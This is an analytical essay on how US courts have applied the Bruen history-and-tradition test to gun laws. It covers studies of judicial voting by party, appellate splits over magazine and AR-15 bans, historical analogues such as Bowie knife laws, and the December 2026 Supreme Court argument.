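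Brown, Epstein and Gulati (2025), in *If Roe Had to Go . . . So Must Bruen*, covered a much longer period, from 2000 to 2023. They collected only "reported" decisions of the lower federal courts, meaning those published in the standard volumes of case reports. Some of these decisions were on related questions, such as whether a defendant's lawyer should have raised a gun-rights claim. For each judge, they recorded the vote, the appointing president's party, and the judge's gender and date of birth.

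After *Bruen*, support for gun-rights claims rose by ten percentage points among Republican appointees and four among Democratic appointees, widening the gap by six points. After *Heller*, by contrast, judges of both parties had moved significantly towards gun rights. The pattern by gender was similar. After *Heller*, support rose from 6 to 21 percent among men and from 0 to 15 percent among women. After *Bruen*, it rose another 11 points among men but did not change significantly among women. The two patterns overlap because Democratic presidents have appointed a larger share of women. Brown and colleagues conclude that the two-step test constrained judges more than the history test does, and repeat the finding in *The Constraining Effect of "History and Tradition"*.

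The size of the party gap depends on which decisions researchers include. In the draft that Axios described, Republican appointees favoured gun rights in 14 percent of decisions after *Bruen* and Democratic appointees in 8 percent. Klerman's *Are Trump Judges Different?* (2026) cites larger differences among Republican appointees from *Guns, Judges, and Trump* (2025), which Brown and her co-authors call a preliminary look at the data. After *Bruen*, Trump's appointees supported gun-rights claims 45 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for other Republican appointees. Republican appointees aged 55 or under supported them about 60 percent of the time, twice the rate of older Republican appointees, while age made no difference among Democratic appointees.

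Brown and her co-authors suspect that some younger judges were hoping for promotion. They also offer a simpler explanation, that Trump, as the first Republican president to choose judges after *Heller*, may have picked them partly for their views on gun rights. The two explanations are hard to separate because so many of the younger Republican appointees are Trump's.

It is also unclear how much of the party gap the history test caused. Adam Samaha and Roy Germano, whose work Ruben and colleagues describe, found no significant party divide in civil gun cases in the federal appeals courts between 2008 and early 2016, but a 21-point gap in cases from 2016 to 2018, when those courts still used means-end scrutiny. Klerman found a bigger difference between Trump's appointees and other Republican appointees in lower-court rulings on the second Trump administration's immigration policies, where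 courts don't use the history test. Trump's appointees sided with the government 58 percent of the time and the other Republican appointees 29 percent, though he had only 40 votes to compare. Brown and colleagues' before-and-after comparison therefore probably reflects changes in both the judges and the test.

### Whether the disorder was temporary

Defenders of *Bruen* can reply that any new test causes confusion until higher courts settle the main questions. Ruben and colleagues chose the first year because few such rulings existed, so their results can't show whether the confusion fades once higher courts rule.

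The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence, analysed more than 1,600 rulings issued between *Bruen* and autumn 2024. In 150 lawsuits seeking to overturn gun laws, Republican appointees sided with the challengers 48 percent of the time and Democratic appointees 13 percent. In the other 1,450 or so rulings, all in criminal cases, the pattern reversed. Democratic appointees ruled for defendants in 30 of 525 cases, or 6 percent, and Republican appointees in 22 of 748, or 3 percent. But two judges in Illinois issued 17 of those 30 rulings. Without them, the rate for Democratic appointees would also be about 3 percent.

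So party made a large difference in civil suits and almost none in most criminal cases. The 35-point civil gap is hard to reconcile with a quick return to agreement. In the first year, the civil gap among federal trial judges was 54 points, or 28 without the New York and New Jersey cases. The Trace's figures include that first year and were counted differently, so they can't show whether the gap was growing or shrinking by 2024. They also cover only a few months after *Rahimi*, which aren't reported separately.

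The evidence since *Rahimi* consists mostly of examples. In September 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Gun Control Laws See a Circuit Court Boost, Rooted in Rahimi* described a series of wins for gun laws in the federal appeals courts. In it, law professor Josh Blackman said that *Bruen* had "raised the bar" for such laws and that *Rahimi* had "lowered it." The same month, Roll Call's *Judges wrestle with latest Supreme Court gun rights opinion* reported that courts were still upholding some restrictions and striking down others, and that experts saw no end to the ambiguity.

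Some later rulings suggest convergence on particular laws. Everytown Law, which supports gun regulation, lists a December 2025 decision in which a California appeals court upheld the state's assault weapons ban, in line with every earlier ruling by the state's courts. An advocacy group's list can't show how common such agreement is. And if *Rahimi* made gun laws easier to defend, judges will conflict less often because governments win more often, even if they still disagree about what the old laws meant.

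The reply is strongest for laws the Supreme Court has now ruled on, and it helps less with new problems, which have no precedent at first.

### Whether the earlier agreement reflected underenforcement

A second reply is that judges did agree more before 2022, but that this was not a good sign. If judges almost always rule for the government, they will rarely contradict one another, whatever the Constitution requires. Bernabei argues that this is roughly what happened after *Heller*. Within a year, federal courts had unanimously upheld the federal gun ban for felons, and before *Bruen* only one appeals court made an exception to it, for two men with old, nonviolent convictions. The appeals courts also upheld every ban on assault weapons and large-capacity magazines that came before them. One California court held that a residential driveway was a "sensitive place" with no analysis beyond a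 citation to *Heller*.

Bernabei also compares success rates under the same standards of review. In gun cases, challengers won 19 percent of the time under strict scrutiny and 10 percent under intermediate scrutiny. In constitutional cases generally, they won 88 and 74 percent of the time. The two groups of cases were not alike, though. Nearly two-thirds of the gun claims after *Heller* came from criminal cases, and Bernabei himself describes some of these as close to frivolous. But weak criminal claims don't explain why challengers to the weapons bans lost every appeal, so the charge of underenforcement has some merit there.

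If the history test had merely corrected lax review, most of the laws struck down under it would have failed demanding review anyway. Willinger (2025), in *History and Tradition as Heightened Scrutiny*, checked this by comparing rulings on the same kinds of law before and after *Bruen*. The earlier rulings he used either applied strict scrutiny or predicted its result. Some came from Louisiana, Missouri and Alabama, whose constitutions require strict scrutiny for gun laws.

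Willinger found that courts using the history test had struck down several laws that would probably have survived strict scrutiny, including the gun bans for people under restraining orders or felony indictment and the ban on guns with serial numbers removed. Brett Kavanaugh had predicted the opposite in 2011, when he was an appeals judge arguing for a historical test. He wrote that it would give governments more flexibility than strict scrutiny. Willinger treats *Rahimi*, which upheld the restraining-order ban, as a correction. He compared selected laws rather than a representative sample, so the history test may not be stricter overall. But some of the early rulings went further than was needed to end underenforcement.

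Bernabei's argument offers another explanation for the party gap. He contends that many courts kept underenforcing the right after *Bruen*, either by accepting old laws that were only remotely similar or by avoiding the historical question. On that view, some of the disagreement is between judges who apply the test and judges who resist it, and a clearer test would not remove that part. The large counts can't settle this because they record only who won. Jacobi and Conley, who read the judges' reasoning, report that judges of every ideology found the test difficult, which suggests that resistance is not the whole explanation.

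## Rulings on magazines and semiautomatic rifles

Counts of rulings show how often judges disagree but reveal little about why. The reasons are easier to see in cases about bans on large magazines and certain semiautomatic rifles, because seven federal appeals courts, called circuits, have now ruled on nearly identical laws. Most circuits cover a group of states, and a ruling by one doesn't bind the others.

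A semiautomatic gun fires once for each pull of the trigger and loads the next round by itself. The magazine holds the rounds and feeds them into the gun, and most of these laws limit it to ten. The main rifle in the litigation is the AR-15, a civilian relative of the military M16. An M16 can also fire automatically, so it keeps shooting while the shooter holds down the trigger.

### Two rulings eight days apart

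Illinois passed its law in 2023, six months after a mass shooting killed seven people at an Independence Day parade near Chicago. The law bans AR-15s, many similar rifles, and rifle magazines that hold more than ten rounds, though existing owners may keep theirs. The Seventh Circuit upheld those restrictions 2–1 in *Barnett v. Raoul* on July 9, 2026.

New Jersey has banned AR-15s and similar semiautomatic rifles since 1990, and in 2018 it lowered its magazine limit from 15 rounds to ten. On July 17, 2026, the full Third Circuit struck down both the magazine limit and the rifle ban in *Association of New Jersey Rifle and Pistol Clubs v. Attorney General*. Four of the 15 judges dissented, and a fifth dissented in part. New Jersey's law is the stricter of the two laws, since the state did not dispute that nobody had ever received a licence for a banned gun. But both courts described the law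 before them as effectively a ban.

Joe Biden appointed the judge who wrote the Third Circuit's opinion, and Donald Trump appointed the judge who wrote the Seventh Circuit's, so the appointing president's party does not explain this split.

Trial courts had already split over the Illinois law. In 2023 two judges in the north of the state refused to block it, while Judge Stephen McGlynn, in the south, blocked it. The Seventh Circuit sided with the state in *Bevis v. City of Naperville* (2023) and sent McGlynn's case back to him. He held a four-day trial and struck the law down.

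McGlynn and the *Bevis* majority disagreed about two comparisons, one of them between the AR-15 and the M16. A US Army manual that McGlynn cited lists the M16's maximum effective rate of fire as 150 to 200 rounds a minute in automatic mode and 45 to 65 in semiautomatic mode. The *Bevis* majority acknowledged that the AR-15 fires more slowly than an automatic M16 but thought the two rifles' similarities mattered more. McGlynn gave more weight to the difference and to the fact that no military has ever issued the AR-15 to its troops.

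The other comparison was between laws. The Seventh Circuit later observed that the trial had added almost nothing on history, because nearly all the new evidence was about the weapons and their uses. McGlynn had read much the same old statutes as the *Bevis* majority but found the dissent more persuasive. The additional fact-finding about the guns did not bring the judges closer to agreeing on what the statutes meant.

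### Agreement on results but not on reasons

The other five circuits ruled for the government. The First Circuit's *Ocean State Tactical, LLC v. State of Rhode Island* (2024) and the D.C. Circuit's *Hanson v. District of Columbia* (2024) concerned magazine limits. Both courts decided only whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the case continues, so the challengers had to clearly show that they would probably win. The Fourth, Ninth and Second Circuits ruled on laws in Maryland, California and Connecticut.

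Governments relied mainly on three kinds of old law, which limited the storage of gunpowder, prohibited trap guns and restricted Bowie knives.

| Court and case | Law | Treatment of the old laws | The problem as the court described it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Circuit, *Ocean State Tactical* (2024) | Rhode Island, magazines | Accepted gunpowder and Bowie knife laws | Mass murder with large magazines | Upheld |
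| Fourth Circuit, *Bianchi* (2024) | Maryland, rifles | Accepted Bowie knife laws | An unprecedented concern raised by new rifles | Upheld |
| D.C. Circuit, *Hanson* (2024) | District of Columbia, magazines | Accepted Bowie knife laws; refused gunpowder and trap gun laws | Mass shootings made possible by new technology | Upheld |
| Ninth Circuit, *Duncan* (2025) | California, magazines | Accepted gunpowder and Bowie knife laws | A component that makes shootings more harmful | Upheld |
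| Second Circuit, *Lamont* (2025) | Connecticut, rifles and magazines | Accepted Bowie knife laws | An unprecedented concern raised by new weapons | Upheld |
| Seventh Circuit, *Bevis* (2023) and *Barnett* (2026) | Illinois, rifles and magazines | Accepted Bowie knife laws | Weapons that are especially dangerous | Upheld |
| Third Circuit, *Association of New Jersey Rifle and Pistol Clubs* (2026) | New Jersey, rifles and magazines | Refused all three | People misusing weapons to harm others | Struck down |

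Six circuits have reached the same result, which fits the convergence that defenders of the history test predict. Some of the agreement may be left over from means-end scrutiny, though, because the appeals courts had also upheld every such law before *Bruen*. The D.C. Circuit upheld the same magazine limit under both tests, applying intermediate scrutiny in 2011 and the history test after *Bruen*. The change of test may have changed the outcome in New Jersey, where a Third Circuit panel upheld the state's ten-round limit under intermediate scrutiny in 2018 and the full court struck it down under the history test eight years later.

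### Whether a magazine is an "arm"

Some courts had to draw an analogy to decide whether the Second Amendment applied at all, before they compared the modern law with historical ones. The amendment protects "arms," and the Ninth Circuit held in *Duncan v. Bonta* that a large-capacity magazine is not an arm. It classed such magazines with founding-era "accoutrements" such as holsters, scabbards and cartridge boxes. That holding was enough for California to win, but the court also found historical analogues for the state's law.

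Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented, pointing out that some modern guns cannot fire without a magazine, while any gun can fire without a holster. He also argued that common use is not part of the definition of an arm, so a judge should not consider a weapon's popularity when reading the text. The Third Circuit cited his dissent on both points. It added that 15-round magazines had been legal in New Jersey until 2018, and that a legislature's changing definition of "large" could not decide what the Constitution covers. The D.C. Circuit was also willing to call magazines arms, because a government could otherwise disable any gun by banning a component such as the firing pin.

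Bumatay has the stronger argument about magazines in general, but this is less clear for capacity above ten rounds, which no gun needs in order to fire. The Ninth Circuit compared the extra capacity to an accessory, while Bumatay and the Third Circuit compared the whole magazine to a gun part. The constitutional text doesn't specify whether to consider the extra capacity or the whole magazine.

### Gunpowder and trap guns

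Many founding-era towns and states limited the gunpowder a person could keep in a building. A 1784 New York law set the limit at 28 pounds, divided among four containers. Governments defending magazine limits argued that both kinds of law restrict how much firepower one person has ready to use. The Ninth Circuit agreed, reasoning that both target the component that makes the harm worse and affect how fast a person can shoot. The First Circuit also accepted the comparison.

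The D.C. Circuit called the idea that these storage laws limited the right to bear arms "silly." The laws were meant to prevent fires, and a Massachusetts law of 1780 stated that its purpose was to protect people who came to help put out fires. The Third Circuit accepted that some of the storage laws arguably worked like a magazine limit, since they restricted how much ammunition a person could keep together, but it rejected the analogy because the reasons for the two kinds of law were so different.

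This example shows the history test at its most useful. The legislature recorded its purpose, which had nothing to do with shootings. Two courts that disagreed about the final result both rejected the comparison, but two other appeals courts accepted it with the same statutes available to them.

A trap gun is rigged to fire when an intruder trips a string or wire. New Jersey banned them before the Revolution. The District of Columbia cited such bans as evidence of a tradition of preventing unacceptable risks to bystanders. The D.C. Circuit thought a tradition defined that broadly came close to means-end scrutiny. It also noted that setting a trap gun is not lawful self-defence, so a ban places no comparable burden on the right to bear arms. The Third Circuit found only one founding-era statute, which it considered too little to establish a tradition. The bans also let owners keep their guns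 if they stopped rigging them.

Courts have found trap gun bans more persuasive as part of a longer list of historical laws. In *Capen v. Campbell* (2025), Massachusetts cited bans on trap guns, Bowie knives, blunt instruments, sawed-off shotguns and machine guns. According to ABA Journal's *State's ban on assault weapons likely constitutional, federal appeals court rules*, the First Circuit found the state's rifle ban consistent with a history of regulating specific weapons once their danger became clear. A list like this can support a broad principle even if no item on it closely resembles the modern law. This is a legitimate way to reason, but the result then depends more on the principle the judge draws from the list than on the individual comparisons.

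### Bowie knives

The most important analogue was the Bowie knife, a large fighting knife that became popular in the 1830s. It typically had a clipped point, which made it pierce more easily. Guns of the time usually needed reloading after every shot, so a man who missed needed another weapon to defend himself. Between 1837 and 1893, most states and territories restricted these knives in some way.

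Most of the statutes only prohibited carrying the knives concealed, and the D.C. Circuit agreed that these were not relevantly similar to a ban on magazines. It relied instead on the few that prohibited almost all carrying, in Texas (1871), Arkansas (1881) and Arizona (1889), and on nineteenth-century court decisions that upheld restrictions on the knives. It also cited later restrictions on sawed-off shotguns and machine guns. It held that together these showed a tradition of regulating weapons "particularly capable of unprecedented lethality."

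The Seventh Circuit also cited laws that made Bowie knives hard to own at all. Tennessee banned their sale in 1838, and Alabama taxed each sale at $100, equivalent to several thousand dollars today. The court quoted an 1859 Texas opinion that called the Bowie knife "the instrument of almost certain death."

The Third Circuit rejected the analogy to Bowie knife statutes for three reasons. First, the statutes came too late, because the circuit's precedent makes the founding era the main period for comparison. Second, apart from some western laws, only Georgia had banned possession outright, and Georgia's supreme court held that ban unconstitutional except as a limit on concealed carrying. Third, New Jersey had not shown that people commonly used Bowie knives for lawful purposes, so restrictions on the knives gave little support for restricting rifles that millions of people own.

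On that last point, the two July 2026 opinions cite the same book, Norm Flayderman's *The Bowie Knife*. The Third Circuit cited its pages on fights, duels and crime. The Seventh Circuit quoted other pages, which describe the knife as "widely carried by Americans of all stripes" and used by upstanding citizens and villains alike, and cited an 1860 dictionary that mentions hunters carrying it. The Seventh Circuit's evidence is stronger, because a weapon can be common among both criminals and everyone else. But the Third Circuit faulted New Jersey for offering only evidence of criminal use, and *Bruen* allows judges to decide on the record the parties compile. The two courts therefore reached different conclusions about the knife's history within eight days, at least partly because the lawyers in each case had submitted different pages.

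The courts also read the carry bans differently. The Third Circuit grouped the Texas, Arkansas and Arizona statutes with the laws of the western territories, which the Supreme Court had dismissed in *Bruen* as temporary and as governing less than 1 percent of the population. But only Arizona was a territory when it passed its law, as Arkansas had become a state in 1836 and Texas in 1845. A better reason to discount the Texas statute, which also covered pistols, was that the Supreme Court had called it an outlier in *Bruen*. This is equally a problem for the courts that relied on the statute.

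The strongest objection to the knife analogy is that the knife laws imposed a lighter burden. A person who could not carry a Bowie knife in the street could usually still keep one at home, whereas a New Jersey resident may not keep an AR-15 anywhere. The sale bans and taxes the Seventh Circuit cited partly answer this objection, because they affected what people could keep at home, but only a few jurisdictions had them. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the difference between a ban and a regulation means much. It pointed out that the law upheld in *Rahimi* could also be called a complete ban on guns for one class of people. But that law applied only after a court had found that a particular person was a threat, while a magazine limit applies to everyone.

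### Whether mass shootings are unprecedented

The absence of founding-era limits on magazines counts against modern limits only if the problem those limits address existed at the founding. The First Circuit thought it did not, calling the use of large magazines in mass murder an "unprecedented and growing" concern that the founders could not have confronted (quoted in News From The States' *Federal appeals court upholds Rhode Island ban on high capacity magazines*).

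In the D.C. case, the challengers replied that guns able to fire more than ten rounds without reloading had existed since the founding and nobody had banned them. The D.C. Circuit accepted both facts but answered that such a ban would have had little purpose, because most guns in 1791 fired a single shot, and guns could not cause widespread concern about mass shootings until they held more rounds and fired them faster.

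The Third Circuit described the problem as people "misusing weapons to harm or menace others," a phrase from *Rahimi*. That problem is as old as the common law. The founders could have responded by banning a class of weapon but did not, which counted against New Jersey. Law360's *Full 3rd. Circ. Wipes Out New Jersey Assault Weapons Ban* reported that some of the court's judges thought the framers could not have foreseen recent advances in technology or how people now use these weapons.

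More historical research would not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about which historical facts describe the problem being regulated. Both could agree that eighteenth-century Americans murdered one another with guns, that groups of armed men sometimes carried out massacres, and that one man with a musket could not shoot dozens of people in a few minutes.

One of the Third Circuit's two reasons for its broad description was that the Supreme Court had done the same in *Rahimi*, where it combined the purposes of two kinds of old law into a single broad one. But the Court did so to find what the old laws had in common, and the result helped the government. The Third Circuit used its broad description to decide whether a modern problem is new, which worked against the government.

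The Third Circuit's other reason was that a narrow description would make every problem unprecedented. That worry is serious, since any crime becomes new if its description includes the latest equipment. But the court's own description is too broad. Nearly every gun law is meant to stop people from misusing weapons, as the court acknowledged, so hardly any gun case could involve an unprecedented concern. *Bruen*'s sentence on unprecedented concerns would then have almost no use, at least where it refers to new social problems.

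The courts that upheld the laws faced the conflict Jacob Charles identified between describing the problem narrowly and describing the laws' purpose broadly. The D.C. Circuit tried to use one description for both, saying that the earlier laws also aimed to stop crime that was unprecedentedly lethal at the time. The laws then have novelty in common, since each generation of legislators restricts the new weapon that is making crime deadlier. This solution is ingenious and fits machine guns well, but Bowie knives less so, because their reputation came from duels and brawls, and a knife did not let one attacker kill a crowd.

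The D.C. Circuit gave "protecting communities" as an example of a purpose so abstract that it would justify anything. Capitol News Illinois reported that the Seventh Circuit also found this purpose far too general. The D.C. Circuit also rejected a California trial judge's narrower question, whether there was a tradition of limiting ammunition capacity, because requiring such a close match would leave governments unable to respond to anything new. It wanted a level of generality between the two, at which the modern law lines up with the "how" and "why" of the old one. Judges still have to decide when two laws line up, and they disagree about that.

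### The nuanced approach in practice

Five circuits have relied on *Bruen*'s nuanced approach to uphold a rifle or magazine ban. The Supreme Court has never applied that approach, so these rulings are the best evidence of what it involves.

No court that explained the approach in detail treated it as a replacement for the history test. The D.C. Circuit still required the government to show an adequate historical analogue. As Wang describes the ruling, the court allowed old and new laws to be compared at a higher level of generality because the concern was unprecedented. The Third Circuit agreed that the approach can at most loosen the comparison. It said that New Jersey would lose even under a looser comparison, because a limit on carrying some weapons is not comparable to a ban on owning a whole class of them.

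The courts disagree more about when *Bruen*'s "nuanced approach" applies. *Bruen* mentions unprecedented societal concerns "or" dramatic technological changes. The D.C. Circuit read "or" literally, so that either is enough, and found both. The Third Circuit took "unprecedented" and "dramatic" to mean that judges should use the approach sparingly. It rejected the approach for New Jersey because the societal concern was old, and said much less about whether the technology had changed dramatically. If the two triggers are separate, an old concern doesn't settle whether the technological change is dramatic. A semiautomatic rifle with a 30-round magazine is a large change from a musket, even if people have always used guns to commit murder.

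The approach has had less effect on which historical period counts. Courts that used nineteenth-century laws usually had independent reasons. The Seventh Circuit noted that the Second Amendment did not bind the states until 1868, and the D.C. Circuit noted that the Supreme Court's examples of permissible limits in *Heller* came from throughout the nineteenth century. The Third Circuit's rule favouring the founding era came from an earlier case about young adults carrying guns. Each court chose the period mainly by a general rule about dates that applied whether or not the weapon was new.

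The courts treated twentieth-century laws as supporting evidence at most. In the Prohibition era, nearly half the states passed laws that the trial judge in the D.C. case saw as limits on high-capacity weapons, and two of them set the limit at a single round. The D.C. Circuit found these laws only "somewhat helpful," because many applied to guns that combined a large magazine with automatic fire. It did not think they could establish a tradition alone, but it used them to confirm one that had begun with laws on knives. The Third Circuit thought twentieth-century laws came far too late to suggest, on their own, a tradition going back to the founding.

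In practice, the nuanced approach lets a judge state the old laws' principle more broadly and not count the silence of early legislatures against a modern law. It is hard to show that either change decided a case. The D.C. Circuit had found its analogue before it explained the approach in detail, and it used the explanation mainly to answer the point about early repeating guns. The Third Circuit said the approach would not have altered its decision.

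The comparison also let judges consider some of the evidence they used to weigh under means-end scrutiny. The D.C. Circuit said its analogue might fail on a fuller record if evidence cast doubt on the link between large magazines and mass shootings. Justia's *Ocean State Tactical, LLC v. Rhode Island* (2024) reports that the First Circuit found no significant burden on self-defence, partly because gun owners could still have other weapons and ammunition. The judges considered whether a law works and what burden it imposes as part of "how" and "why," despite Justice Thomas's warning in *Bruen*.

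### The argument that no analogy is needed

Mark Smith, a lawyer who writes in support of gun rights, argued in *What Part of "In Common Use" Don't You Understand?* (2023) that courts upholding these bans had misread the Supreme Court. In his view, the Court had already done the historical analysis in *Heller*. He argued that only the tradition of banning "dangerous and unusual" weapons can support a ban on a type of weapon, and that a weapon in common use for lawful purposes is not unusual. On this reading, a court that finds common use must strike down the ban and has no reason to consider historical laws on knives or gunpowder.

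The challengers and the dissenting judge in *Hanson* took the same position. The D.C. Circuit answered that the Supreme Court spent about forty pages of *Bruen* examining historical analogues, even though nobody in that case disputed that handguns were in common use. Those pages would have been unnecessary if common use settled everything. This answer is weakened by a difference between the cases, since *Bruen* concerned a limit on carrying handguns rather than a ban on owning them. Smith can reply that *Heller* had not already settled the question in *Bruen*, so the Court needed more history there.

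All weapons are dangerous, so the word "dangerous" in "dangerous and unusual" adds nothing on its own. The D.C. Circuit suggested reading the phrase as a single idea, "uncommonly dangerous," much as "nice and warm" means pleasantly warm. On that reading, a popular weapon could still fall within the tradition. Under the Third Circuit's reading, a weapon in common use for lawful purposes can never be dangerous and unusual.

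The Third Circuit came close to Smith's position but did not fully adopt it, because it treated common use as part of how a law burdens the right, not as a separate rule. It held that *Heller* and *Bruen* together show no historical support for banning a class of weapons in common use, and said that this principle resolved the case. It discussed the laws on knives, trap guns and gunpowder only to show that a fresh comparison would lead to the same conclusion.

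Whether common use is decisive explains more of the conflict with the Seventh Circuit than any disagreement about the knives does. If it is decisive, the old statutes hardly matter. If it isn't, a court can accept or reject several of them and still uphold the law, as the D.C. Circuit did. The Supreme Court may soon choose between these readings. It heard challenges to AR-15 bans in December 2026 and seemed closely divided, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026).

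## How popularity and timing decide cases on new weapons

If common use settles whether a government may ban a weapon, the result depends partly on when legislatures act. If they ban a weapon as soon as it appears, few people ever own it and it stays unprotected, but the Constitution would protect the same weapon if they waited twenty years and millions of people bought it.

Justice Breyer made this objection in his *Heller* dissent, where he accused the majority of circular reasoning. The Seventh Circuit agreed in a 2015 case about a Chicago suburb's rifle ban. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that "a law's existence can't be the source of its own constitutional validity."

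The test isn't strictly circular, because a judge can check how many people own a weapon, but earlier laws helped determine that number. The AR-15 is an example. The US Solicitor General, D. John Sauer, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, traces the rifle to 1956 in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (Sauer, Dhillon and colleagues, 2026). The brief notes that several companies made their own versions after the patent expired in 1977. Congress restricted the manufacture of new ones in 1994 but let the restriction lapse in 2004.

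*Viramontes v. Cook County* (Cavedon, Neily and Greenberg, 2026), a summary of a brief by the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that Americans now own an estimated 20 to 30 million AR-15s. If Congress had renewed the 1994 assault weapons ban, that number would probably be much smaller, although manufacturers were already selling altered versions that complied with it. The case for protecting the rifle would then be weaker, even though the rifle would be just as dangerous.

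### Stun guns

Jaime Caetano carried a stun gun because she feared a violent former boyfriend, and Massachusetts convicted her under a law that banned private possession of stun guns. The state's highest court upheld the conviction, reasoning that stun guns were not in common use when the states ratified the Second Amendment, were "unusual" because they were a modern invention, and were poorly suited to military use.

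The Supreme Court rejected all three reasons in *Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016), a short unsigned opinion without a dissent. Since *Heller* extends the Second Amendment to modern arms, a weapon can't be unusual merely because it is new. But the Court sent the case back without deciding whether the Amendment protects stun guns, or how many people must own a weapon before its use is common.

Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, would have gone further. In a passage Sauer and colleagues quote, he wrote that the pertinent question is whether law-abiding citizens commonly possess the weapon for lawful purposes. He thought stun guns met that test because dealers had sold hundreds of thousands of them to private citizens and 45 states appeared to allow them. The Massachusetts court struck down the state's ban in 2018.

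Under Alito's reasoning, one state can't keep a weapon uncommon by banning it early, because sales in other states count against the ban. If most states had copied Massachusetts's ban when stun guns first appeared, he would have had few sales to cite.

### Machine guns

Congress acted much earlier on machine guns. It imposed a tax and a registration requirement in 1934, and in 1986 it barred civilians from owning any machine gun not lawfully owned before the ban took effect. The number available to private buyers therefore can't grow, however many people want one.

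In August 2024, Judge John Broomes, a federal trial judge in Kansas, dismissed charges against a man accused of possessing a machine gun. The Washington Examiner's *Courts issue conflicting gun control rulings despite Supreme Court guidance* reported that he held the government had not shown through historical analogues that the ban fitted the country's tradition of gun regulation. The government had relied on the old offence of going about armed with dangerous and unusual weapons. Broomes said that offence concerned frightening people in public, whereas the modern law punishes simple possession. He also noted that the country had more than 740,000 registered machine guns.

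The machine gun figure is higher than "hundreds of thousands" might suggest for stun guns, so a simple count doesn't explain why one weapon is protected and the other is not. But the machine gun figure includes guns held by police forces and dealers. In a 2016 case from Texas, federal appeals judges used a figure of about 176,000 machine guns in civilian hands and concluded that machine guns were unusual.

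Broomes's ruling applied to one defendant and left the federal ban in place. Andrew Willinger told the Washington Examiner he did not expect other courts to adopt the judge's view, and Jacob Charles suggested the ruling might not survive an appeal. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Kansas, reversed it in 2025.

The outcome was not surprising, since the *Heller* majority had said it would be startling if the 1934 restrictions on machine guns were unconstitutional. Sauer and colleagues also treat automatic fire as a feature that has traditionally justified bans. That argument relies on tradition rather than on how many people own the weapon, but the problem of timing remains, because the tradition began in the 1920s and 1930s, when legislatures restricted machine guns before many civilians had bought one.

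### Guns without serial numbers

In cases about home-made guns, judges must first decide which group of weapons to count. Federal law has long required licensed manufacturers to put a serial number on every gun so that police can trace it, but it did not require this of people who made guns for their own use. Delaware banned the possession of untraceable guns in 2021. In *Rigby v. Jennings* (2022), federal trial judge Maryellen Noreika granted a preliminary injunction against that ban and a related ban on making such guns. She found that the state had not shown that the guns were outside common use or identified a tradition of similar laws.

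The full Fourth Circuit reached a different result in *United States v. Price* (2024), which concerned the federal ban on guns with their serial numbers removed. A trial judge had held the ban unconstitutional. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that such guns are not in common use for lawful purposes because a law-abiding person would have no good reason to prefer one for self-defence.

The two rulings are compatible, because a person who files off a serial number usually has something to hide, while a hobbyist who never added one may not. But each ruling depends on how the judge describes the weapon, since a pistol fires the same way with or without a number. If the relevant group is "handguns," nobody doubts that they are in common use. If it is "handguns without serial numbers," the court has to count a group that exists only because of a legal requirement. Judges therefore have to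 decide how broadly to define the group before they can count its owners.

The Supreme Court has not resolved this. In 2025 it upheld a federal rule requiring serial numbers on many gun parts kits, but decided only that an existing statute authorized the rule. Laws against sharing computer files for printing guns raise the separate question of whether code is speech.

### The rifle cases in the Supreme Court

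On December 2, 2026, the Supreme Court heard challenges to two bans on AR-15s and similar rifles, one in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and one in Connecticut. The question, as set out in the Court's *Viramontes v. Cook County, IL* (2026), is whether the Second and Fourteenth Amendments guarantee a right to possess these rifles. The Connecticut case is *Grant v. Higgins*. Some news reports call the Illinois case *Khaya v. Cook County* because Cutberto Viramontes is no longer among the challengers.

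Connecticut first restricted rifles such as the AR-15 in 1993. It tightened its law in 2013, after the mass shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, and again in 2023, according to *Amy Coney Barrett confronts gun rights lawyer on 'social problem' of AR-15s* (Gooding, 2026). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2025) refused to block the law, partly because people could still buy many other weapons for self-defence.

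Peter Patterson, the challengers' lawyer, argued that governments may not ban arms that people commonly use for lawful purposes. Elizabeth Prelogar, who defended both bans, proposed a test based on the weapon's technical capabilities. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported that she would let legislatures ban an "unusually dangerous" weapon, however popular, if those capabilities make it an outlier among arms. The headings in *Brief for the Cook County Respondents*, by Burke, Loizon and colleagues, present the county's law as a response to technological change and unprecedented concerns, terms that match the wording of *Bruen*'s nuanced approach.

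Under Patterson's test, the government loses if enough people own the weapon for lawful purposes, while Prelogar's requires a judge to decide how dangerous a weapon must be to count as an outlier. Justice Barrett questioned both lawyers about these problems. She told Patterson that his position left legislatures "without a lot of options" for dealing with mass shootings, which he had agreed were a social problem. He replied that they could still restrict the carrying of weapons, keep guns from violent felons and pass red flag laws, which let courts remove guns from people who seem dangerous. They might also be able to treat schools as sensitive places, he said.

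These measures regulate people and places, so they don't address the concern of a legislature that believes the weapon itself is the problem. But Barrett also said that Prelogar's reasons for banning AR-15s "would seemingly translate right over to semiautomatic handguns," which *Heller* protects. According to Bragg (2026), in *Supreme Court asks*, Prelogar answered that the rifles have greater range and cause worse wounds. Justice Alito also pressed her on how to distinguish firearms by how dangerous they are.

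That is difficult because the answer depends on which killings a judge counts. Bragg cites a study that found assault weapons in roughly 30 percent of fatal public mass shootings between 1966 and 2023. In 2024, however, rifles of every kind were involved in 3 percent of reported gun murders and nonnegligent manslaughters, compared with 53 percent for handguns. The rifle therefore looks more dangerous than the handgun if a judge considers the worst single attacks, but less dangerous if the judge considers all killings. To apply Prelogar's test, a judge needs a reason to prefer one measure, and is unlikely to find it in the old laws.

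Justice Elena Kagan thought it "inconceivable" that no state could ban a technology because of its "super dangerous qualities." She noted that the Court has said the law is not trapped in amber and judges must be sensitive to new technology and new social problems. Sauer, arguing for the federal government in support of the challengers, said the people should decide what is too dangerous. Kagan replied that people who wanted grenade launchers would then get them, and the people of Connecticut who didn't want them would have no say. Sauer answered that a weapon must be in common use for lawful purposes, Gooding reported.

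His answer works for grenade launchers today because few people own them, but it doesn't address Kagan's point about who decides. If 40 states allow a weapon and it becomes popular there, that popularity also limits what the other ten may do. Connecticut restricted AR-15s for more than 30 years, but under a national count, its residents' lack of AR-15s would not help the state defend its restrictions.

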